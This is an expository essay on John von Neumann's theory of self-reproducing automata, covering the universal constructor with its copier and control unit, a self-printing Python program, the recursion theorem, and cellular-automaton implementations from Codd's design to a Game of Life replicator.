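# Von Neumann's self-reproducing automata and whether a machine can do more than its designers intend

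## The question von Neumann asked

A self-reproducing automaton is a machine that builds copies of itself out of simpler parts. John von Neumann (1903–1957), a Hungarian-American mathematician who had worked on some of the first electronic computers, showed in lectures in 1948 and 1949 how such a machine could be organised. His larger question was whether a machine can produce another machine more complicated than itself, or whether something is always lost in the process. The same doubt underlies the more familiar question of whether computers can ever do more than their designers put into them.

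In December 1949, von Neumann described two beliefs to an audience at the University of Illinois. He said that both seem obvious and that each is the negation of the other. The lecture appears in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), a posthumous edition of his lectures and drafts.

One belief, drawn from factories, is that construction is degenerative, meaning that a machine can build only machines less complicated than itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the pieces it makes, and the reason seems quite general. If automaton A is to make automaton B, A must contain a complete description of B, along with rules for how to behave while assembling it. A therefore contains everything in B and more.

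The other belief comes from looking at living things. Organisms reproduce themselves, and over long periods they have given rise to more complex ones. Today's organisms descend from ancestors so much simpler that von Neumann found it inconceivable that the ancestors held any description of their descendants. He noted that a human being also comes from something as small as a gene. But a gene acts only inside another human organism, so it may need to carry no more than "a few cues for a few alternatives". That explanation doesn't apply to evolution, which began with simple entities in lifeless surroundings.

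Some notation makes the conflict between the two beliefs clear. If c(X) is the complication of X, the factory belief implies that c(A) > c(B) whenever A builds B. An organism that produces another just like itself would then need c(A) > c(A), which is impossible. Complication could only decrease from one generation to the next, whereas it has often increased in evolution. Anyone who wants to keep both beliefs has to say that organisms and machines obey different laws on this point.

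In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the printed version of a 1948 lecture, von Neumann called the situation an "apparent conflict of plausibility and evidence" and asked whether any of it could be stated rigorously. He told his Illinois audience that nobody understood organisms well enough for this purpose, so he would stick to machines that people understood completely because they had made them, if only on paper. A single fully described machine that builds its own equal would refute the general claim that machines can only build things simpler than themselves, though it would not prove that nature uses the same method.

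He also knew that the project would draw opposite objections. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, quotes him in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) as not wishing to be bothered with the objections that everybody knows automata can reproduce themselves and that everybody knows they cannot.

### Automata, descriptions and complication

Comparing a lathe with a living cell requires terms that apply to both. Von Neumann used "automaton" to mean a machine described only by its states and by fixed rules for how it responds to inputs, whatever it is made of. Computers are automata in this sense, and so are nervous systems if we ignore their chemistry.

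Von Neumann deliberately ignored the chemistry. He argued that the study of organisms divides into two problems: how the elementary parts work, and how they combine into a functioning whole. He set the first problem aside by treating the parts as "black boxes", which give definite responses to definite stimuli and whose inner workings need not be examined. The parts must then be chosen sensibly. Someone who starts with whole organisms has nothing left to explain, and someone who starts with atoms will get stuck in physics long before reaching any question about organisation. Von Neumann thought that about a dozen kinds of part would do. He acknowledged that anyone who proceeds this way has "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

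Von Neumann modeled his approach on a theory of computing machines that the English logician Alan Turing had published about twelve years earlier. A Turing machine has a finite number of states and works on a long paper tape divided into squares, each of which holds either a dot (read as 1) or nothing (read as 0). The machine reads one square at a time. Its present state and the symbol it reads determine which state it enters next, whether it moves along the tape, and which symbol it then writes. A complete list of these rules fully describes the machine.

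Here is a very small one, which will be called M:

| Present state | Symbol seen | Next state | Move | Write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | one square on | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | one square on | 0 |

If M starts in state 1 on an empty tape, it writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. A different machine, U, has a tape that carries M's table in code. U keeps a note of the state M would be in and the symbol M would read. The note starts as "1, 0". U searches the coded table for the line that begins with those two entries, finds the instruction to write 1 on the next square, writes 1 on a stretch of tape reserved for M's output, and changes the note to "2, 1". Then it searches again, writes 0, and changes the note back to "1, 0". U is now producing M's sequence, although none of U's own rules concern alternating digits. If its tape instead carried the table of a machine with ten thousand states,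 U would work the same way but take longer.

Turing proved that a universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other Turing machine can, if it has a description of that machine. The result is surprising for much the same reason that self-reproduction is. Von Neumann asked how one automaton could be at least as effective as any other, including one of twice its size and complexity. This is possible because the extra complexity is in the instructions. Von Neumann concluded that longer instructions can make up for a simpler machine, provided the machine has reached a certain minimum level of complexity.

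That does not yet settle anything about construction, because a Turing machine only marks a tape. The tape is also a different kind of thing from the machine that reads it. Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reproducing Ideas*, an introduction to a reprint of von Neumann's work, calls this separation "unphysical", since in real hardware the components that store data are as universal as those that process it. Von Neumann changed the scheme so that the machine, its instructions and its product were all made from the same stock of parts, which meant that an automaton could produce another automaton.

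Von Neumann never managed to define the last of the basic terms, complication. He called the idea "vague, unscientific, and imperfect", and explained it as "effectivity in complication, or the potentiality to do things". It depends on how involved a thing's operations are, regardless of how intricate its structure is. A heap of a million loose girders has far more parts than a clock but far less complication. He thought it was too early for a stricter definition. Physicists had studied simple mechanical and thermodynamic systems for a long time before they could extract correct concepts of energy and entropy, and he expected complication to need worked examples first too.

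Later in the same lecture, however, he departed from this meaning by using "the crudest possible standard", the number of elementary parts. He said he expected his conclusions to hold on that measure too. The difference matters because the factory belief is more convincing about what a machine contains than about what it can do. For example, a workshop that holds the full plans of a chess computer contains more than the computer does, but it may still be unable to play chess.

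### The lectures and the manuscript

People speculated about self-reproducing machines before there were computers. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) includes a long mock treatise on machines that evolve and reproduce with human help. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of the subject, rigorous work on how to design such a machine began only in the 1940s, and von Neumann did almost all of it in the early years.

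Why he took it up is less certain. Arthur Burks, the philosopher who edited the papers, admitted in his introduction to von Neumann's book that he did not know. He guessed that the problem grew out of practical work on computers, because von Neumann believed that engineers could not build machines beyond a certain size without a theory of complicated ones. *From Idea to Reality* makes the stronger claim that self-reproduction and evolution were his means of getting machines complex enough to solve real scientific problems.

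Von Neumann tried the ideas out in June 1948, in three talks to a small group of friends at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He presented them publicly on 20 September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, a meeting on the brain and behaviour, and the paper was published in 1951. In a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, he described it as only a "sketch". His five Illinois lectures in December 1949 went further. In the autumn of 1952 he began a long technical manuscript, in which the machine occupies a grid of identical cells, and worked on it for about a year. In March 1953 he gave the four Vanuxem Lectures at Princeton under the title "Machines and Organisms", and the last was on self-reproduction.

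Von Neumann did not want to write up those lectures, so the mathematician John Kemeny wrote an article based on them and on the manuscript's first two chapters. Kemeny (1955), in *Man Viewed as a Machine*, described the self-reproducing machine to readers of *Scientific American*, with an introductory line that raised the question of whether man is only a machine. Von Neumann died in 1957 and left the manuscript unfinished. Burks corrected its errors, worked out how to complete the design, and published the manuscript with the Illinois lectures in 1966.

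The tape recording of the 1949 Illinois lectures came out badly and no longer exists, and the typescript had gaps and unintelligible passages. Burks rebuilt the text with the help of two sets of notes taken by listeners. Much of the phrasing is partly his, which limits how far one can rely on the exact words. The conflict between the two beliefs does not depend on his reconstruction, because the Hixon paper contains the same argument in von Neumann's own lightly edited prose.

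### Five questions, four answers

The manuscript opens with a list that turns the puzzle into separate problems. In plainer words than von Neumann's, the questions are these:

- **(A) Logical universality.** When can a class of automata perform every logical operation that finite means allow? Can a single automaton do so, given a standard attachment such as a tape?
- **(B) Constructibility.** Can one automaton build another out of suitable raw materials, and which automata can a given one build?
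- **(C) Construction-universality.** Is there an automaton that can build every other automaton?
- **(D) Self-reproduction.** Can an automaton build others exactly like itself, and can it carry out further tasks as well, such as building some other machine on request?
- **(E) Evolution.** Can construction progress from simpler types of automaton to increasingly complicated ones? And, given a suitable definition of "efficiency", can it go from less efficient to more efficient ones?

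Turing had already dealt with (A). Von Neumann promised to answer (B), (C) and (D) affirmatively by designing a machine for each, without claiming that it was the smallest or best possible. The draft does not fulfil that promise, because it breaks off before the unit that handles the tape is complete.

Von Neumann was cautious about (E). He wrote that an affirmative answer would have limited value until someone stated the question less ambiguously, and the word "efficiency" troubled him most. One of his Illinois remarks suggests why. He said it is meaningless to call an automaton good or bad, or fast or slow, without specifying the environment in which it operates. A human being, for example, is well equipped for the surface of the earth but hopeless at the bottom of the ocean. Shannon took efficiency to mean success in adapting to an environment, which is reasonable but leaves the choice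 of environment open.

In the manuscript's few paragraphs on evolution, von Neumann suggests that an automaton could alter the description it passes on in response to what has happened to it, and that collisions between independent automata competing for the same space might act as a kind of natural selection. He thought both ideas needed much more analysis. On the part of (E) that concerns complication alone, he had told the Illinois audience with some confidence that above a certain threshold machines can build machines more complicated than themselves, although he had no definition of complication.

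### What it would mean to exceed a maker

"Can a machine exceed its maker?" has at least three meanings, and von Neumann's argument addresses only one of them directly.

A machine might exceed its maker in the sense of being more complicated than the machine that built it. This comparison need not involve a human. The factory belief denies that machines can exceed their makers in this sense, and von Neumann affirms that they can.

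A machine may also perform a task better than its designer, as any pocket calculator does at long division. The calculator builds nothing, and its designer knew what it would do.

Finally, a machine may do something that its designer did not foresee or did not want. Programs with bugs routinely do this, and they usually perform their tasks worse than their authors would have.

None of the three meanings implies another. A self-reproducing machine could have offspring more complicated than itself and still be worse than its human designer at every task anyone cares about, and its offspring might follow the designer's plan exactly. Yet people often confuse these meanings when they argue about machines and their makers. They treat a proof that machines can build machines more complicated than themselves as proof that machines will outdo human beings. They also treat the remark that a machine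 only carries out its instructions as a limit on how well it can perform, when the remark is at most an objection to the idea that the machine can surprise its designer.

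## How the universal constructor reproduces itself

In his last Illinois lecture, von Neumann began with a machine shop that could copy any object. A tool in the shop would go over the object, list its parts and their connections, and build a second one from the list. Such a tool comes close to self-reproduction, because someone could have it copy itself. But since the tool always makes a description before it builds the copy, von Neumann saw a simpler method, in which the designer writes the description in advance and puts it on a tape.

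φ(X) is the description of machine X, written as a string of binary digits. Von Neumann suggested that at first it should list the steps for building X in order, rather than the parts of X and how they fit together. He thought that exact definitions of all the kinds of part would fill at most two printed pages. The same code would then work for every machine that could be made from those parts.

### The cycle

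The construction needs three machines. A, the universal constructor, builds a machine X out of loose parts by following its description, φ(X), and uses up the description tape in the process. B, the copier, turns any description into two identical ones. C, the control unit, switches A and B on at the right times, joins what they produce and detaches it.

A and B alone don't show that a machine can build something at least as complicated as itself. A can build X only if someone supplies a description of X, which is on any reasonable view as complicated as X. B can copy a tape, but two copies are of no higher order than one. Von Neumann conceded both points to his audience before he introduced C.

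Suppose the combined machine A+B+C holds φ(X). C first runs B, which leaves two copies of φ(X). C then runs A, which builds X from one of them. Finally, C joins X to the other copy and releases the pair, so the product is X+φ(X). Now let X be A+B+C:

| What C does | What exists afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) |
| Runs B | (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) |
| Runs A, which uses up one description | (A+B+C) + (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) |
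| Joins the new machine to the remaining description and releases both | (A+B+C) and, separately, (A+B+C) + φ(A+B+C) |

The offspring is identical to the parent as it was at the start, but the parent has lost its tape and cannot reproduce again. In his commentary on von Neumann's lecture, Burks points out that the parent can keep a tape if B makes three copies. If the tape also describes another machine, D, the offspring will have D attached.

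The 1948 lecture presents the same idea with different letters and in a different order. There, D stands for A+B+C together, I_D for the instruction that describes D, and E for D with I_D inserted. C runs A first and then B, which copies the instruction for the new machine. In this version, A must leave the instruction intact for B to copy, so the parent keeps its tape.

In 1948 von Neumann argued that using a description of a machine to build that same machine is not circular, because the steps have a definite order. D is complete before anyone writes I_D, and attaching I_D to D changes nothing in D. In 1949 he made the point in terms of variables. The designs of A, B and C refer to X without specifying it, so he was free to choose an X that contains A, B and C.

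The choice works only if A can build A+B+C. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) cite a warning from Barry McMullin, a researcher on artificial life, that this is not guaranteed for an arbitrary stock of parts. McMullin also notes that a constructor able to build everything is far more than self-reproduction requires, since A only needs to be able to build A, B and C.

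The premise of the factory belief is true, since the parent does contain a complete description of the machine it builds. But it doesn't follow that the parent must contain more than its offspring, because the offspring also receives a description. The parent can supply this by copying its own tape, without holding any description of the tape.

### Why it works from a description

Von Neumann gave several reasons for using a tape instead of having the machine inspect itself, and they grew more serious over time. In 1949 he said only that machines are awkward to copy because their parts connect in all directions, which makes it hard to keep track of the parts already listed. A tape avoids this problem because it runs in a line.

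His manuscript of 1952–53 gives a deeper reason. The copier has to stimulate a part and observe the response to find out what state the part is in. A working machine may react by changing somewhere else, so the copier would alter the machine while trying to record it. A tape avoids this problem because it doesn't change when the copier probes it.

He also suspected a logical obstacle like the one in a paradox named after the French mathematician Jules Richard. The paradox starts with a list of every English expression that defines a rule for assigning 0 or 1 to each whole number, such as "1 if the number is odd, otherwise 0". We can then define a new rule that gives each number n the opposite of what the nth rule on the list gives it. This definition is also an English expression, so it must be on the list, say in position k. But then the new rule must give k the opposite of what it gives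 k, which is a contradiction. Von Neumann thought it "very likely" that direct copying would run into a similar problem, but he offered no proof, and Burks had to guess what argument he had in mind.

A tape cannot hold a complete description of itself in von Neumann's code, because the description would always be longer than the tape. In the manuscript, machines are patterns in a grid of cells, and the description records the state of every cell in a rectangle around the machine. A rectangle of n cells needs a description at least 2n + 12 cells long. If the description also had to cover its own tape, which is ℓ cells long, then ℓ would have to be at least 2(n + ℓ) + 12, which is always greater than ℓ. Von Neumann knew of no variant of the code that avoided this problem directly.

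Von Neumann solved this problem by leaving the tape out of the description, φ(A+B+C), which covers only A, B and C. A interprets the description and builds a machine without a tape. B then supplies the tape by copying the digits one by one. Because B copies the digits without interpreting them, a copier of fixed size can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann regarded copying as the decisive step for this reason.

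The machine uses the same description twice, once as instructions and once as a mere string of symbols. Rocha (2025), in the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, calls these the active and passive roles of the description. Freitas and Merkle also hold that this double use avoids the paradox of self-reference.

### A program that prints its own text

The problem of a description that must contain itself also arises in ordinary programming, where it has the same solution. An example is writing a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. A single command that prints quoted words can't do this, because the quoted words would have to include the command and another set of quoted words, and so on without end.

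The following program, in the language Python, works:

```
phi = 'print("phi =", repr(phi)); print(phi)'
print("phi =", repr(phi)); print(phi)
```

The first line stores an exact copy of the second line as text, under the name `phi`. This text does not contain the first line. When the program runs, the second line first prints `phi =` followed by the stored text in quotation marks, which `repr` adds. This reproduces the first line. It then prints the stored text without quotation marks, which reproduces the second line.

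The stored text corresponds to φ(A+B+C), and the second line corresponds to A+B+C. In the second line, the command that prints the text in quotation marks corresponds to B, because it copies the description, keeping it as a description. The command that prints the text without quotation marks corresponds to A, because it turns the description into the thing described. The order of the commands corresponds to C.

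A's task is trivial here because the description and the working line consist of the same letters. The program also prints its offspring without starting it, whereas in von Neumann's manuscript the parent finishes by sending the new machine a single pulse that starts it.

The general result behind this trick is the recursion theorem, which the American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. For any program F that takes the text of a program as input, the theorem guarantees that there is a program e that does, without any input, what F would do with the text of e. For example, if F prints the text it receives, e prints its own text, and if F counts the letters in that text, e counts its own letters.

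To prove this, for any program text t, let q(t) be the text of a program that runs t with t's own text as input. Let G be a program that takes a text t, computes q(t), and runs F on the result. Let e be q(G). Running e runs G on G's own text, so G computes q(G), which is e, and runs F on e. As in the construction of the self-reproducing machine, the same text is used both as a program and as data.

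*The Recursion Theorem*, a page of university course notes, presents the theorem as the solution to a puzzle much like von Neumann's. The theorem shows that a program can produce a copy of itself, but not that a physical machine can find and assemble the parts for one.

### Rosen's paradox

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, argued in 1959 that the notion of a self-reproducing automaton seems to be inconsistent. He treated an automaton as a function, which turns inputs into outputs. If an automaton outputs itself, the function is one of its own values. Mathematicians usually define a function as a set of pairs, each made up of an input and its output. A function f that turned some input a into f would have to contain the pair (a, f), which itself contains f. It seems that we would need to have f already in order to define it.

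Löfgren (1968), in *An Axiomatic Explanation of Complete Self-Reproduction*, replied that such a function is strange but not contradictory. Loops in which a set ultimately contains itself conflict with one axiom of set theory, the axiom of restriction, which the other standard axioms neither prove nor refute. A mathematician can therefore deny that axiom and allow the loops, and the theory will still be consistent if it was consistent before.

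He also rejected an earlier reply by Guttman (1966), who thought that the paradox disappears if the offspring differs slightly from its parent. If the offspring can do everything the parent does and more, its function contains all the parent's pairs, including the one in which the offspring is the output, so the loop returns.

Rosen's charge concerns what Löfgren, in his reply, calls complete self-reproduction, in which nothing from outside may contribute. The cell and von Neumann's automaton reproduce in a weaker sense, since they use materials they did not make. Löfgren points out that this ordinary kind of self-reproduction raises no logical difficulty and that its possibility follows easily from Kleene's theorem.

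Rosen's argument is a problem only if we identify the machine with its function. The self-printing program outputs text, which determines the function the program computes but is not itself that function, so the program can print its own text without any set having to contain itself. Similarly, a constructor outputs an assembly of parts rather than a function.

### Parts floating on a lake

The outside help consists mostly of parts. *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes an endless lake with unlimited numbers of every kind of part drifting at random on its surface. The constructor floats among them and picks up what it needs. Burks named this the kinematic model because it deals with motion and contact but ignores forces.

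The most detailed list of parts comes from the private talks of June 1948, which Burks reconstructed from listeners' notes and memories. It has eight kinds. Four of them are logical and handle signals:

- The stimulus organ sends out a pulse if any of its inputs receives one.
- The coincidence organ does so only if both its inputs receive one.
- The inhibitory organ does so if one input receives a pulse and the other doesn't.
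- The stimuli producer is a source of pulses.

The other four do the building. A girder gives the machine a rigid frame and carries no signals. A fusing organ welds two parts together when it receives a pulse, and a cutting organ undoes a connection. A muscle shrinks to zero length when stimulated and returns to its original length when the stimulus stops.

To join two girders, the constructor could use one muscle to pull the chosen points together while another pulls in the tip of a fusing organ. A pulse to the fusing organ then welds the girders, and the muscles relax. The constructor identifies parts by testing them as they drift against two feelers. A part that passes on a signal may be a stimulus organ, one that does not may be a girder, and one that contracts is a muscle.

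The tape is made of girders too. They form a zigzag chain, in which a joint with an extra girder represents 1 and a joint without one represents 0. The constructor can therefore write with a fusing organ and erase with a cutting organ, and it needs no special material for its descriptions.

Von Neumann left fuel out of this first design and thought of adding a battery later as another kind of part. Muscles contract without using energy, and nothing has to overcome a force. He doesn't seem to have explained how muscles are attached to other parts or detached from them, and he never gave a full set of rules for how the parts interact. Burks thought they would be hard to write and probably not worth the trouble. The model's motion is too far from real physics and chemistry to be of much interest in itself, and too far from logic to explain how the machine is organised. Von Neumann turned instead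 to a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states, in which no parts have to move.

### The same division of labour in cells

Von Neumann himself made the comparison with living things in 1948, saying that the instruction functions roughly as a gene and that B performs the fundamental act of reproduction by duplicating the genetic material. As Rocha notes, an experiment published in 1944 had already identified DNA as the carrier of genetic information, but Watson and Crick did not publish its structure until 1953.

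Later observers matched the parts of the scheme to parts of the cell. The table adds the self-printing program to the correspondence that Freitas and Merkle report:

| 1949 scheme | Self-printing program | Living cell |
|---|---|---|
| φ(A+B+C), the description | The stored text | DNA |
| A, the constructor | The command that prints the text bare | Ribosomes, which build proteins, and their supporting machinery |
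| B, the copier | The command that prints the text in quotation marks | DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA |
| C, the control unit | The order of the commands | Molecules that switch genes on and off |

The most important similarity is that the description is used in two ways. DNA polymerase copies a stretch of DNA in the same way whatever protein it codes for, while ribosomes build the protein that the code specifies. The individual components correspond less closely, and Freitas and Merkle warn that cells have complexities that the scheme lacks.

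In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called the chromosomes "the architect's plan and the builder's craft in one". The biologist Sydney Brenner, who helped discover messenger RNA, used von Neumann's scheme to correct him. In an interview with Web of Stories, Brenner said that chromosomes describe the means of carrying out the plan but do not contain those means. He credited von Neumann with getting this right before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

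In von Neumann's terms, Schrödinger had confused φ with A. The tape φ(A+B+C) includes full instructions for building a constructor, but nothing happens until an existing constructor reads it, so a parent has to pass on a working machine as well as a tape. Chromosomes also contain proteins, so Brenner's correction applies most exactly to the DNA sequence.

Biologists do not seem to have taken the idea from von Neumann. Brenner told Web of Stories that the two lines of work crossed in about 1953, when von Neumann had started from abstract logic and Watson and Crick from the molecule. He said that nobody connected them then, and that he did so himself a little later. The agreement is more impressive because biologists found the two uses of DNA without being led to look for them by von Neumann's work.

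Von Neumann noted that the comparison is inexact, because the constructor A needs a complete description of whatever it builds, whereas he thought a gene probably holds only cues. In Rocha's example, a gene specifies the order of the amino acids in a protein, and the chain then folds into its working shape without further instructions. A description can leave out whatever the parts do by themselves. Von Neumann left this shortcut out of his design, though he thought nobody could claim to understand the natural process without explaining it.

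## Self-reproducing machines in grids of cells and in physical parts

Von Neumann could prove little about the machine on the lake because he had no complete rules for how its parts behave. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-American mathematician, suggested to him that the problem would be easier to treat mathematically if space were divided into cells, each containing the same small automaton. Such a grid is now called a cellular automaton.

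Von Neumann first imagined the grid in three dimensions. Freitas and Merkle report that his colleague Herman Goldstine remembered him buying the largest box of Tinker Toys he could find and building his cells from the pieces. Goldstine and the engineer Julian Bigelow showed him that two dimensions were enough.

Cells in the grid stay in place and only change state. Burks points out that this reverses the relation between motion and self-reproduction. A machine on the lake reproduces by moving parts around, whereas the only way to move an object in the grid is to copy it to the new place and destroy the original.

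### Twenty-nine states

Von Neumann's grid is an infinite sheet of square cells, and each cell has four neighbours, the cells that share an edge with it. At each time step, every cell takes a new state that depends only on its present state and those of its neighbours, and the same rule applies everywhere. All but a finite number of cells start out empty. An empty cell surrounded by empty cells stays empty, so nothing happens far from the machine.

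The 29 states fall into a few groups:

| Group | States | What the cells do |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | Serve as raw material, and as insulation between working parts |
| Under construction | 8 | Turn from an empty cell into a working part |
| Signal-carrying, ordinary | 8 | Carry pulses in one of four directions (each direction with or without a pulse) |
| Signal-carrying, special | 8 | Do the same, but their pulses erase ordinary cells and junctions |
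| Junction | 4 | Combine, split and delay pulses |

A signal-carrying cell, or arrow, points to one of its neighbours. It accepts a pulse from any other side and, one step later, passes it on in the direction it points. If two lines of arrows run into it, a pulse from either is enough to make it send one. A junction sends a pulse only if every ordinary arrow pointing at it carries one. The pulse goes out two steps later to all the neighbouring arrows that don't point at the junction.

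These cells can compute "or" and "and", but none of them computes "not". Von Neumann left it out on purpose, because a "not" cell would send out a pulse whenever it received none. A half-built machine that contained one would start running and might interfere with its own construction. The machine instead gets the effect of "not" by erasing a cell in a signal line and then rebuilding it.

Pulses also turn empty cells into working parts. When an arrow sends a pulse into an empty cell, the cell enters one of the eight construction states. Each pulse counts as a 1 and each missing pulse as a 0, and after a few steps the digits determine which of nine parts the cell becomes: one of four ordinary arrows, one of four special arrows, or a junction. For example, 1111 produces a junction and 10000 produces an ordinary arrow pointing right.

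A single ordinary pulse erases a special arrow, and a single special pulse erases an ordinary arrow or a junction. This is why the grid needs two kinds of arrow.

The tape is a row of cells in which an empty cell represents 0 and an ordinary arrow pointing down represents 1. In the version Burks describes, the machine reads a cell by sending the sequence 10101 into it. If the cell is an arrow, all five digits come out at the other end. If it is empty, the first four digits turn it into a downward arrow, and only the last 1 gets through. Reading therefore changes every 0 into a 1, so the machine has to restore the 0 before it moves on.

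### The constructing arm

The machine builds at a distance with an arm made of two parallel lines of arrows, one ordinary and one special. Signals from the machine travel along both lines to the tip.

Suppose the arm points right, with the special line above the ordinary one. To advance the arm, the machine sends pulses along the special line to build two special arrows in the empty column ahead. The upper arrow points down to the lower one, which points back at the tip of the ordinary line. One pulse through them erases that tip. The machine then sends the sequence 10000 along the ordinary line to rebuild the tip as an arrow pointing right, into the new column. Further steps of the same kind leave the whole arm one cell longer, with its tip in the original form.

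To build a machine, the constructor reads from its tape the position and size of a rectangle, followed by the state of every cell in it. It then goes through these steps:

1. It extends the arm to the top of the rectangle.
2. It runs the arm across the top two rows, then pulls it back, writing the cells of both rows as it retreats.
3. It moves down two rows and repeats this until the rectangle is full.
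4. It sends a pulse into the bottom left cell from below, which starts the new machine, and withdraws the arm.

The constructor writes only while the arm is retreating, so the arm never has to pass through finished work. If the new machine needs a tape, the constructor adds one before it sends the starting pulse. The constructor reproduces itself when the rectangle contains the constructor and the new tape is a copy of the old one.

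The procedure works only for machines that begin at rest, with every cell either empty or an arrow or junction with no pulse in it. Ten cell states meet this condition. The constructor is therefore universal only for these machines and cannot build every pattern that someone could draw on the grid.

No machine could build them all. Burks gives the example of a cell under construction with junctions all around it. Junctions cannot build anything, so no earlier pattern could have led to this one, and it can exist only if someone puts it there at the start. The American mathematician Edward Moore named such patterns "Garden-of-Eden" configurations. Moore and John Myhill showed that for a broad family of grids, such configurations exist essentially whenever two different patterns can lead to the same next one. This is true of von Neumann's grid, where erasing loses information about what was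 there before.

The restriction does not reduce computing power. For any finite automaton, there is a machine in the grid that begins at rest and, once started by a pulse, simulates that automaton.

### From the manuscript to a running machine

In his preface to von Neumann's book, Burks says that the errors in the unfinished manuscript ranged from small slips to some that required considerable redesign. He says they spread because later components reuse earlier ones. His added chapter completes the unit that handles the tape, redesigns part of it, and supplies the constructing arm and its control unit. James Thatcher later simplified some of the components and published a full design for a universal Turing machine in the same grid.

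Von Neumann had ideas for other models to follow the grid but completed none of them. He planned one in which each cell would be made from something like a nerve cell, which needs a certain amount of stimulation to fire and then tires for a while. In a lecture he suggested that a cell needing two inputs, with a fatigue period of six steps, might supply most of the 29 states. Another model would have replaced the separate cells with continuous equations like those for diffusion in a fluid. He also considered a version in which chance plays a part.

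The first simulation of von Neumann's grid model ran in 1994, long after he designed the model. Kemeny's 1955 article put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the time to simulate. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995), by Pesavento, describes how he and Renato Nobili built the 1994 simulation.

Pesavento and Nobili changed von Neumann's rule, mainly because signals cannot cross directly in his grid. Von Neumann had solved the problem with a shared line called a coded channel. The channel turns an incoming pulse into a short code, which travels along the line and sets off only the decoders that match it. This works for one signal at a time and takes up a lot of space. Pesavento and Nobili gave the junction three extra states in which pulses pass straight through each other, so their cells have 32 states. The new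 junctions can also store a single digit, and using them made the machine much smaller.

The change makes this machine slightly different from von Neumann's, but it does little to weaken his result. Pesavento says that the main operations of the two machines correspond, and that a more elaborate rule would let signals cross without extra states.

Pesavento's constructor goes over its tape several times. It finds out where the new tape should go, then measures the old one by moving the writing arm forward one cell for each digit. It copies the tape as the arm comes back, then builds the machine. Von Neumann gave the same order in 1949, with copying (B) before construction (A). Measuring and copying the tape took about 280,000 of the 449,127 steps in a demonstration run.

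### Fewer states, larger machines

The British computer scientist Edgar Codd, who later invented the relational database, wanted to design a self-reproducing machine with simpler cells than von Neumann's. By his own account, he bet a fellow student a beer that he could. He published his design, whose cells have eight states, in 1968. Because each cell does less, the machine needs far more of them.

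Nobody built Codd's design for about forty years. Hutton (2010), in *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer*, presents a working version with 284 million cells, whose main body is 56,000 cells high. According to the abstract, four problems would have kept the original from working, and Hutton could correct all of them with minor changes.

Hutton ran the machine on a desktop computer at 50 million steps per second and estimated that it would need 1,000 years to copy itself at that speed, so nobody has watched it finish. This hardly matters for Codd's purpose, since Hutton describes the thesis as an existence proof and not a practical suggestion. But the evidence that the machine can make a complete copy is an argument from its design, whereas other constructors have gone through the whole cycle.

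The Game of Life, devised by the British mathematician John Conway, is the simplest grid in which anyone has built such a machine. Its cells are live or dead and have eight neighbours, counting diagonals. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Conway planned a universal constructor in this grid, but it was never built. Others later built patterns that use universal construction to travel by making a new version of themselves further along, but these produced only a limited number of offspring.

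cp4space's *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), an article on the mathematician Adam Goucher's blog, presents the first machine in the Game of Life whose number of descendants has no limit. It can build up to four copies of itself, one in each direction, and then it destroys itself. It also does a job besides reproduction, like the extra machine D in von Neumann's scheme. It receives a number from each of its four neighbours and looks up the combination in a table with 4,096 entries, which determines whether it builds any offspring and what number it sends out. As a result, the whole machine behaves like one cell in a larger cellular automaton, whose rule the programmer can choose by filling in the table.

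The article measures how complicated a grid's rule is by the number of binary digits needed to specify it. The table uses this measure, with the figure for von Neumann's rule calculated in the same way:

| Machine | Cell states | Binary digits in the rule | Size or running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's design, 1952–53 | 29 | About 100 million | About 200,000 cells with tape, on Kemeny's estimate |
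| Pesavento and Nobili, 1994 | 32 | About 168 million | 449,127 steps in a demonstration, which may not have been a full self-copy |
| Codd's design, built by Hutton | 8 | 25,056 | 284 million cells and about 1.6 × 10^18 steps per copy |
| Game of Life machine, 2018 | 2 | 18 | So large that each pixel of Goucher's video covers about a million cells |

With fewer states, the rule does less and the machine has to do more. Codd's machine, for example, is over a thousand times the size Kemeny estimated for von Neumann's. Good engineering matters too. A design by Devore, which cp4space says Hightower built in 1992, is much more efficient than Codd's and copies itself in a reasonable time. (That date is hard to reconcile with Pesavento's claim that his was the first working universal constructor.) According to cp4space, Goucher and William Buckley also shortened the tape of a self-copying constructor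 from more than 100,000 binary digits in the first versions to 8,920 ternary digits, which hold as much information as about 14,000 binary digits.

Much smaller patterns, such as Christopher Langton's loop, can copy themselves but cannot build arbitrary machines.

### Blocks, trains and cubes

Since the 1950s, people have also built self-reproducing systems out of physical parts. None of these systems is a universal constructor. They can be very simple because most of the difficult work goes into making the parts beforehand.

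In 1957 the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger described a system made of two kinds of wooden block, *A* and *B*, which can hook together as *AB* or as *BA*. According to *From Idea to Reality*, loose blocks shaken in a narrow channel collide but never link up. But if the channel contains one linked *AB* pair, that pair tips the blocks that hit it into the right position to form more *AB* pairs. A *BA* pair produces only *BA* pairs. Penrose later built longer chains that reproduce somewhat as DNA does, with each unit lining up a partner.

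The blocks came ready-made, in shapes Penrose had designed to hook together in this way, and the shaking supplied the energy. A pair passes on one piece of information, the order of its two blocks, through direct contact, and carries no separate description of itself.

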